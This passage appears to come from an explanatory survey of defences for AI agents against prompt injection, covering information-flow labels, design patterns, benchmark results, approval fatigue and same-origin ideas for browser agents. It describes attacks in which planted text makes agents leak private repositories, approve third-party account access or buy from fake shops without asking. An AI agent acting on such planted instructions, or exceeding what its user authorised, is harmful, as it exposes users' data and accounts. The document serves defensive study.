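A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from another inherits that value's tags. Here `address` comes from `notes`, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one requiring the recipient to be a trusted address. If the check fails, it can block the email or ask the user.

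Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees. However, the guarantees depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. He doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he finds such settings difficult himself.

### Labels for trust and readers

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by its trustworthiness and permitted readers and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related Microsoft system called FIDES. It lets the agent choose its next step as it goes, whereas CaMeL fixes a program in advance.

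Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is T if the data comes from a trusted source and U if it doesn't. The reader label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both may read it:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels, and T ⊔ U = U, where T means trusted and U means untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read a trusted report, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read an untrusted email, then a text based on both is untrusted, and only Ben and Cara may read it.

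FIDES checks each tool call against two policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if the data's label lists every recipient as a permitted reader.

The leak through GitHub's server shows how the labels work. The table follows an agent that reads everything into one context.

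| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks about open issues | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| The agent reads the attacker's issue | U, everyone | U, everyone |
| The agent reads the private repositories | T, owner only | U, owner only |

The model now tries to open a public pull request, which everyone can read. Only the owner may read the context, so the reader label blocks the call. The integrity label would block it too, because the attacker's issue made the context untrusted.

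The two labels differ in other cases. If the agent had never read the private repositories, only the integrity label would stop an attacker from having it open an unwanted pull request. If no attacker were involved, only the reader label would stop the model from publishing private data by mistake. A developer can also allow calls that satisfy either policy. The owner could then deliberately publish a private file, as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted first.

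### Keeping labels from spreading

An agent like the one in the table soon becomes useless, because a single untrusted email taints everything it does afterwards. FIDES therefore uses variables, as the two-model design does. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, while leaving everything else visible.

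Sometimes the planning model has to know something about what the hidden text contains. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can limit a quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planning model that answer. A hostile email can force the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the planning model. The attacker may get a false meeting into the calendar but can't turn the task into a bank transfer.

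### Patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for general-purpose agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends building agents for narrower jobs and describes six patterns that share one principle: after an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

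The most restrictive pattern is the action selector. A customer-service model, for example, chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order or opening the password settings. The model never sees the result of the action, so text that a tool fetches can't influence it.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but they can change the email's contents.

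Map-reduce suits large sets of documents. For example, to find this month's invoices, the agent gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The agent then emails the files marked as invoices to the accounts department. At worst, a hostile file gets included, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real invoice.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the original wording before the model writes its reply. Of the two remaining patterns, one is Willison's pair of models and the other uses programs like those CaMeL generates.

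Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten case studies, from a booking assistant to a software engineering agent. Developers can use the patterns to work out in advance what an attacker could still change, which they can't learn from a filter's success rate.

### Security and completed tasks

Most measurements of these systems use AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a fixed attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The policies therefore provide the security, and the variables help the agent complete more tasks under them. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's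 o1, which handled variables better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the policies grew from 8 points to 16.

The labels in that test were unusually good because the researchers knew which fields AgentDojo's attacks used and marked those fields as untrusted. But a developer has to guess where attacks will come from.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injection of the kind it is designed to stop. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reported much less favourable results from testing an adapted version of CaMeL. It also tested an adapted version of Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules written for the task.

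| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers | None | 77% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | None | 50% |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | 24 of 629 | 61% |

The difference between 77% and 30% is large. The developers' figure comes from running CaMeL with OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, and CaMeL depends on its model writing correct programs. The adaptations may also have reduced its performance. The security results were consistent across both tests, so the uncertainty is about how much work CaMeL can do.

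### Attackers who adapt

Developers mostly tested these systems against fixed attacks, the same practice that had made filters look better than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent against an attack adapted to it (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents.

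Over three runs on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. However, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues point out that their adapted attack may have been weak, since it did worse than the standard one. They tested one defence on one small model, so their results provide little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES.

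*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test the same month, covering ten defences and five main models, with automated attacks that adapted to each defence. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeed. Progent allowed 7.7% on the same model. Adaptation more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but also relies on a language model's judgement, though the rate was at most 9.0% on three of the main models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

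These rates are far below the rates adaptive attackers achieved against filters and training in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But the attackers in *AutoDojo* were much more limited, with six rounds of revision per target, so the comparison is only suggestive. The design of CaMeL and FIDES is a better reason to expect them to resist adaptive attacks, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

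### Harm that gets past the limits

Restricting a model's actions does not stop it from passing on false information. If a hostile review persuades the quarantined model that a hotel is excellent, the user gets a bad recommendation even though every policy worked as intended. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks of this kind from its scope. They may matter more as people rely on agents for medical or financial advice, where the user rather than the agent takes the harmful action.

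An agent's choices can also leak information. Suppose an agent posts a harmless public notice only when a private file mentions a merger. The notice contains nothing secret, but anyone who knows when the agent posts it can infer that the file mentions a merger. FIDES tracks the data in a tool call but not what someone could infer from the call itself. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a stricter rule would block almost every public action after the agent had read anything private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system.

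Both systems also depend on correct labels. In FIDES, according to Narisetty and colleagues, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. CaMeL and FIDES normally trust the user's own messages, so a paragraph that a user pastes in from a hostile website has the user's authority.

### Approval prompts

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is safe, most systems ask the user to approve it. In 2023 Willison predicted that this would fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and later evidence supports his prediction.

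The largest body of data is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands, but an experiment gives stronger evidence of it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

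The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product. However, independent work is consistent with the study's findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt gave too little information. For example, it might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

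Better permission prompts may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while previews of changes and summaries of plans give the user more to judge. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejections show that people read plans, though some must concern a plan's quality rather than its safety.

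Anthropic has instead handed most of the decisions to a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In August 2026 the classifier became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Before then, another company tried 720 injection attacks on three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09% and the attackers had developed their texts against an older model. The classifier is clearly better than an inattentive user, but it is still a model making a judgement, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

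### The NSA's recommendations

Organisations can also restrict an agent from outside, whatever its design. The NSA recommends treating every tool call as potentially high-risk and giving each MCP process only the access it needs. If a server doesn't need sensitive files or the internal network, the operating system should block its access to both. The agency also recommends running each tool in a sandbox, using features such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows, and keeping tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data.

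A sandbox limits what a server can do to the machine, which would help against malicious code. It wouldn't have stopped the GitHub leak, because the leak went through a legitimate service, but least privilege would have.

For outgoing traffic, the NSA advises a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods of access. This is a good defence against sending data to an attacker's own server, as happened in the EchoLeak demonstration. But a company whose agent uses GitHub has to allow GitHub, and in the GitHub leak the attacker read the stolen data on GitHub itself. The proxy would have to distinguish reading an issue from opening a public pull request, so it needs to restrict methods as well as addresses.

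The NSA also wants organisations to log every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved, and to send the logs to their usual security monitoring. The arguments are important because in Invariant Labs' email test, nothing else revealed the attacker's address. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so failed calls can give early warning. Logging can't undo a leak, and full logs hold private data, so they need protection too.

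The agency also criticises approval workflows that don't ask again when an approved server gains new capabilities, which leaves users open to rug pulls.

### Whether agents remain useful

The main objection to all these limits is that they remove what makes agents useful. People delegate work because they don't want to spell out every step. Of AgentDojo's banking tasks, 44% require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, and FIDES blocked many of them by design. If a user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in an untrusted file, FIDES has to block the payment.

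Tasks that let fetched text decide what the agent does are the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open and tested a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action entirely to the fetched text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In the other two groups, where the user at least named the action, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases. A defence that protected only precisely worded requests would leave the most vulnerable tasks unprotected.

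Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how restrictive labels spread through a system and block more and more of its work, which they call label creep. They simulated groups of agents that split tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Linking agents directly reduced the spread, because sensitive data passed through fewer intermediaries. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also reduced it, but neither change prevented it. The simulation contained no language model and never removed a label, so it can't show how much work a real system would lose. But it supports their conclusion that rearranging agents isn't enough and that developers need safe ways to relax labels. FIDES's yes-or-no answers are one example.

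*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the shell, the program through which coding agents run commands. Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so Flowsh tracks which files and websites the command reads as it runs and updates the labels accordingly. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command finishes. If the labels allow the changes, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise, it asks the user about the actual changes rather than the command. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh has to check them before they are sent.

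Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for anything it couldn't guarantee was safe. On office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 points fewer. In a separate test without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) reports a similar result for browser agents, with labels on the parts of web pages.

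The comparison somewhat overstates Flowsh's advantage, because few people would use a permissive sandbox that prompted them so often. Counting prompts also doesn't show whether users answer the remaining ones more carefully, though Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to expect it, since refusals fell as prompts accumulated. The drop of 8 to 10 points in completed tasks is still much smaller than the one for FIDES in 2025, when the policies and variables together lowered the average from 84% to 50%. The benchmarks differ, so not all of that improvement is due to better design. Many organisations would probably accept the loss for an agent that handles private files and reads the open web.

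## What browsers taught about keeping sources apart

Information-flow labels stop strangers' text from directing an agent's actions. Since the 1990s, browsers have used a cruder rule, based only on the address code came from, to keep strangers' code away from users' accounts.

### One program with many logins

Netscape released its Navigator 2.0 browser in March 1996. According to MacManus's *1996*, it added JavaScript, which lets a page run small programs in the browser, and frames, which put several documents on one page. Browsers also came to hold cookies, short pieces of data that a site stores and gets back with each request, and sites used them to recognise logged-in users. The same program therefore held a user's sessions with a bank, a mail service and an employer, and ran code from any other site the user opened. Without a rule separating sites, a script on a gossip site could have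 loaded the bank's page in a frame and read the balance.

That rule is the same-origin policy, which Mozilla's *The Same Origin Policy* also dates to Navigator 2.0. It stops a script or document from one origin from reading or changing a document from another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Take these two addresses:

- `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`
- `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html`

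`http://www.example.com/page.html` and `https://www.example.com/page.html` may well show the same page, but the first has the origin (http, www.example.com, 80) and the second has (https, www.example.com, 443), so a script in one can't read the other. Changing `page.html` to `page2.html` wouldn't change the origin, because the path isn't part of it.

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy by comparing scheme, host and port, without assessing a script's purpose, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a more plausible script. But the policy treats everything from the same origin alike, which is why cross-site scripting works. A script hidden in a forum comment has the forum's own origin.

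### Forged requests and the secret token

The same-origin policy limits what a page can read, but a page can still send requests to any site, and the browser traditionally adds the user's cookies for that site. An attacker can build a page that makes a visitor's browser send a payment order to the visitor's bank, which pays because the order arrives with a valid cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) describes a vulnerability to it on the New York Times website, which the newspaper has since fixed.

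*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reports that Gmail had a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) vulnerability in late 2007. It says an attacker used the flaw to forward all of one man's email, though a footnote adds that he later repudiated the story. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues) says that CSRF attacks turn browsers into confused deputies. The attacker chooses a request, and the browser sends it with the user's cookies, which give it the user's authority.

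The most popular remedy is a secret token. When the bank sends a user its payment form, it includes a value that nobody else can guess, and it accepts an order only if the value comes back. One way to compute the token is

t = H(k, s)

where s identifies the user's session, k is a key that only the bank knows, and H is a keyed fingerprint function like the one that protected prices in hidden form fields. Suppose the token in Ann's form is 5f2c. An order from that form arrives with 5f2c and goes through. An order from the attacker's page arrives with Ann's cookie but no token, and the bank rejects it. The attacker's page can't read the token from the bank's form, because the same-origin policy forbids that.

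Barth and colleagues found that many sites misused the secret tokens meant to block forged requests. A tool called NoForge added the token to every link on a page, including links to other sites, which exposed it to those sites. Developers also often left login forms unprotected. An attacker could use such a form to log a visitor into the attacker's own account at a search engine, and later read the visitor's searches.

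Sites could instead check the Referer header, which names the page a request came from. To test whether this was practical, the researchers bought 283,945 advertisement views and recorded the requests. A site that required the header would have shut out roughly 3% to 11% of users on unencrypted connections, mostly because networks removed it, apparently for privacy. The researchers proposed a new Origin header containing only the scheme, host and port. Developers still forget to check where a request came from, as in the WebSocket flaw in MCP's Python SDK disclosed in July 2026.

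### Twenty years of additions

Other protections came years later. *How the Web Tangled Itself* (Stock, Johns and colleagues, 2017) used the Internet Archive to study about 500 leading sites for each year from 1997 to 2016. The table shows when Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer began supporting five protections, and how many of the sites used each in 2016.

| Protection | What it does | First browser | All three | Sites in 2016 |
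|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP-only cookies | Hides a cookie from scripts | 2001 | 2008 | Over 40% |
| Content-sniffing header | Stops the browser guessing a file's type | 2008 | 2016 | Almost 47% |
| X-Frame-Options | Limits which sites can show a page in a frame | 2009 | 2010 | 53% |
| Strict Transport Security | Makes the browser use encrypted connections | 2010 | 2015 | Almost 30% |
| Content Security Policy | Lists where a page may load code from | 2010 | 2012 | Under 10% |

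Content Security Policy gives the most protection against cross-site scripting, but it was the least used because it often requires changes throughout a site, whereas a developer can add the frame header to one page at a time. Only three sites used sandboxed frames, which restrict what an embedded page can do. In 2016, about 8% of the sites still had a cross-site scripting flaw in the code they sent to browsers.

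Developers also skipped optional checks. Browsers let pages of different origins send each other messages, and each message includes the sender's origin. In 2016, more than half of the sites that received such messages had at least one receiver that never checked the origin. Stock and colleagues conclude that new features should be easy to deploy and that their security should be mandatory. MCP also leaves some important protections optional, including a human's ability to deny a tool call.

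### How an agent carries data between sites

A browser agent is an agent that uses tools to operate a web browser. It reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms, often in a browser where the user is already logged in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with an agent built in.

The browser still applies the same-origin policy to scripts, but the policy doesn't cover the agent. An agent can read a page on one site, keep the text in its context, open a second site and type the text there. People do the same when they copy and paste, and the policy has always allowed it because the person decides what to copy. An agent may instead copy text because it is following instructions on the second site.

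Agents receive a page as a screenshot or as text derived from its code, so the model usually can't tell which site or company supplied a piece of text. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that a shop's own checkout button and an outside company's advertisement both arrive as plain text. Some of the web's checks also assume a person at the screen, who can see the address bar and decides whether a site may use the camera. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user.

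Passing the browser's record of origins to the model would be of limited help, because a script loaded from another company runs with the page's origin, and everything the script adds gets that origin too. On 1,270 real pages, the browser treated the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that outside parties had created or changed. JavaScript's creator, Brendan Eich, had seen a related problem and proposed in *The Same-Origin Saga* that scripts from other sites get a distinguishable origin of their own.

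*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. In its benchmark, SOPBench, the agent first handles private information on one site, such as a bank, and then does an ordinary task on another, where an attacker has planted text. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs.

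Leak rates varied widely by type of site. Hand-written attacks on BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent running GPT-5.4, leaked data from a personnel site to an imitation of Reddit 3% of the time. The rate was 100% from most sites to an imitation of Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page. Without the attacker's text, the researchers saw no leaks between separately visited pages. Agents did leak every time the private page was in a frame and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, though that request was ambiguous.

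### Approvals the user never asked for

An agent can also act with the user's login. Many services let outside applications request access to an account and rely on the account holder to press the approval button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) tested whether text on a page could make an agent press that button.

In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. In the other, the user asked the agent to do some setup work without saying where the account's billing data should go. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 controlled the agent. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, the agent approved access for an application the user hadn't named, or registered an address the attacker chose to receive the billing data. It never did either in 92 runs where harmless text replaced the attack.

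The secret token doesn't help here because it shows only that a request came from the service's own form, and the agent opens and submits that form as a person would.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of 10 attacks still succeeded. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the untrusted text and used standard login vocabulary, only one of 10 attacks succeeded with the same instruction. A developer who had tested only on the earlier pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

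A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the approvals that the user's task named, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected it every time. It also accepted all 73 approvals that users had asked for. But after a rejection, the agent often passed the attacker's request on to the user. In 49 of 53 runs of the summary scenario, its final answer recommended approving the access.

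The 73 out of 73 result comes from one planted note per scenario on a test site that never required the user to log in again, so it isn't a general success rate. The simple program that checked requests also only had to recognise the two forms of authorised request that Hossen had written, whereas real users phrase their requests in many more ways. A real service would also need a way to determine whether an agent was using the session, and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't influence.

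### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues propose restoring the same-origin policy for agents. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from, and text the agent writes inherits the labels of whatever went into it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it asks the user.

SOPGuard reduced leaks on SOPBench to zero, slowed the agent by 2% to 6%, and did not significantly change how many tasks the agent completed. Websites don't have to do anything to support it, because every page already has an origin. But it prompts the user about any transfer between sites, including those the task requires, and it does not check what happens within a single site.

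### Prismata

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) draws on the comparison with cross-site scripting to define "cross-site prompting", an attack in which text planted on a legitimate site turns a visitor's agent against the visitor. Its system tries to remove both the planted text and the controls an attacker would want the agent to use.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. For example, a review sits inside a list of reviews, which sits inside the product page. For each button, link or form field, Prismata shows a language model only the user's task and the chain of elements from the top of the page to that control. If the task is to buy a bow tie, the model should disable the change-password button. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence that decision because it isn't in the chain.

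A second process works down the tree and labels content by who wrote it, such as the site's developer or one of its users. It stops at the first sign of outside text, such as a "Reviews" heading, and gives everything below that point the same label. Prismata then hides the outside text or makes it read-only.

This works only if outside text rarely appears in the chain above a control without warning. Villa and colleagues looked at 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 real pages and found 94 such cases, or about 0.1%. Language models did the labelling, so the true number may differ.

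In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and failed most of its tasks even with no defence, so the test is weak evidence of how much Prismata would reduce a capable agent's completion rate. Prismata doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task, such as a fake review that leads a shopping agent to buy the wrong product.

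Iqbal objects that labels inferred by a language model depend on the kind of judgement that attackers exploit. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and has the model consider one element at a time. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got through its planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner, and the most these could do was produce a request for the user's consent. But INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, which can include visitors' comments.

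### SPIDES

In SPIDES, the browser system by Zverev and colleagues, the user lists the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites label each part of a page to show whether its content is trustworthy and who may read it. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

A shop page might show a price, a customer review and the last digits of a saved card. The shop marks the review as untrusted and the card digits as readable only by the user and the shop. As in the two-model design, the agent receives the price but only placeholders for the review and the digits. It can buy the product without reading either. If the agent requests the review, SPIDES reveals it and treats everything the agent does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text.

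The rules for actions depend on the site because the same click might open a menu or delete an account. On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, the agent can click or submit a form only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The agent can type without submitting, or act on an untrusted site, if the receiving site is allowed to read the data. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, and it asks the user about any other action that breaks a rule.

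To test the system, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks were meant to leak data, and the other half were meant to make the agent take a harmful action.

The tests also assumed a worst-case adversary. In 50 of the attacks, once the planted instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's. The other six attacks planted false data rather than instructions, and the models responded to those normally. The attack success rate therefore mostly measures the defence rather than the model's susceptibility to planted instructions. It is also higher than an attacker could expect against a model that sometimes ignores such instructions.

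The table combines the results for both kinds of attack and for all tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SOPGuard | Tasks completed: SPIDES | Successful attacks: SOPGuard | Successful attacks: SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% | 53% | 0% |
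| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% | 73% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. With SPIDES, the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. Three models completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer than with no defence. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more with SPIDES than without it, because its provider's safety filters blocked some responses to documents containing passwords, and SPIDES hid those documents from the main model.

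A rival system called UCM also hides untrusted text from its main model, but it lets a second model send back short answers, such as a number. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks against it succeeded, all by supplying false data.

The zero result for SPIDES depends partly on the user. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, but most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through. With users like these, some of the attacks that SPIDES stopped by asking would succeed.

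### Whether the same-origin policy suits agents

Zverev and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for agents, and they support each claim with a case from their tests.

In the first, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both are on the same site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address leaked in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented every leak.

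In the second, the user wants to check a discount on a speaker against its price on a shopping search engine. The agent has to pass the product's name from one site to the other, which is harmless. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, and SPIDES did so in four.

The first case is convincing, and the web's history supports it. The same-origin policy never stopped cross-site scripting, which also happens within a single origin. But SPIDES's own reader labels list whole sites, so they can't distinguish a private settings page from a public profile on the same site. SPIDES stopped the leak through its rule against clicking "save" under untrusted influence. If the agent had published the address by mistake, with no attacker involved, SPIDES would have allowed it.

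The second case shows that SOPGuard asks too often, not that the policy is unnecessary. SPIDES relies on the browser to keep advertisements in frames separate from the rest of the page and to stop one site's scripts from reading another's. It also uses origins to define whom the user trusts and who may read what. The argument is that agents need finer rules on top of the browser's.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, because its developers built it to stop data from crossing between sites, not to stop many of the attacks tested. Of the 56 attacks, 26 stayed within one site, and 28 were meant to trigger an action rather than leak data.

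### Who would label the web

SPIDES had perfect labels in these tests because the researchers built the sites. On the real web, thousands of site owners would have to add labels and keep them correct as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels with the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, and expect them to add little work for most owners.

Earlier protections suggest otherwise. Content Security Policy also relies on site owners to describe their own pages, and under 10% of leading sites used it four years after all three major browsers began supporting it. Iqbal adds that an owner can't label everything, because outside scripts add content while the page is running and the owner doesn't always know what those scripts load.

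The default makes this worse, because SPIDES treats any unlabelled element on a trusted site as trustworthy and public. A forum that forgot to label its comments would expose its users' agents to every commenter, and neither the forum nor the users would get a warning. This is the opposite of the mandatory security that Stock and colleagues recommend. Treating unlabelled content as untrusted would be safer, but SPIDES would then interrupt users constantly on sites that hadn't added labels.

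A company could still use SPIDES now for an agent that works only on its internal sites, because the company writes the pages and runs the agent. Prismata and SOPGuard are easier to deploy on the open web because they need nothing from site owners, but they give weaker protection.

### Sandboxed frames in MCP Apps

MCP reuses one of the browser's protections, the sandboxed frame. Servers can send interactive pages through MCP Apps, and hosts display them in these frames. A sandboxed frame can give its contents their own origin, so that a script inside can't read the page around it. Few websites chose to use sandboxed frames, but they are part of the design of MCP Apps.

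Model Context Protocol adds two further safeguards. Servers declare their page templates in advance, so a host can review them before anything runs. When the user presses a button in the page, the resulting action goes through the same logging and consent steps as an ordinary tool call.

The frame isolates a server's code but not the text the server sends to the model. A weather server's page can't read a mail server's page, but a hidden instruction in the weather server's tool result still enters the model's context alongside the user's mail.
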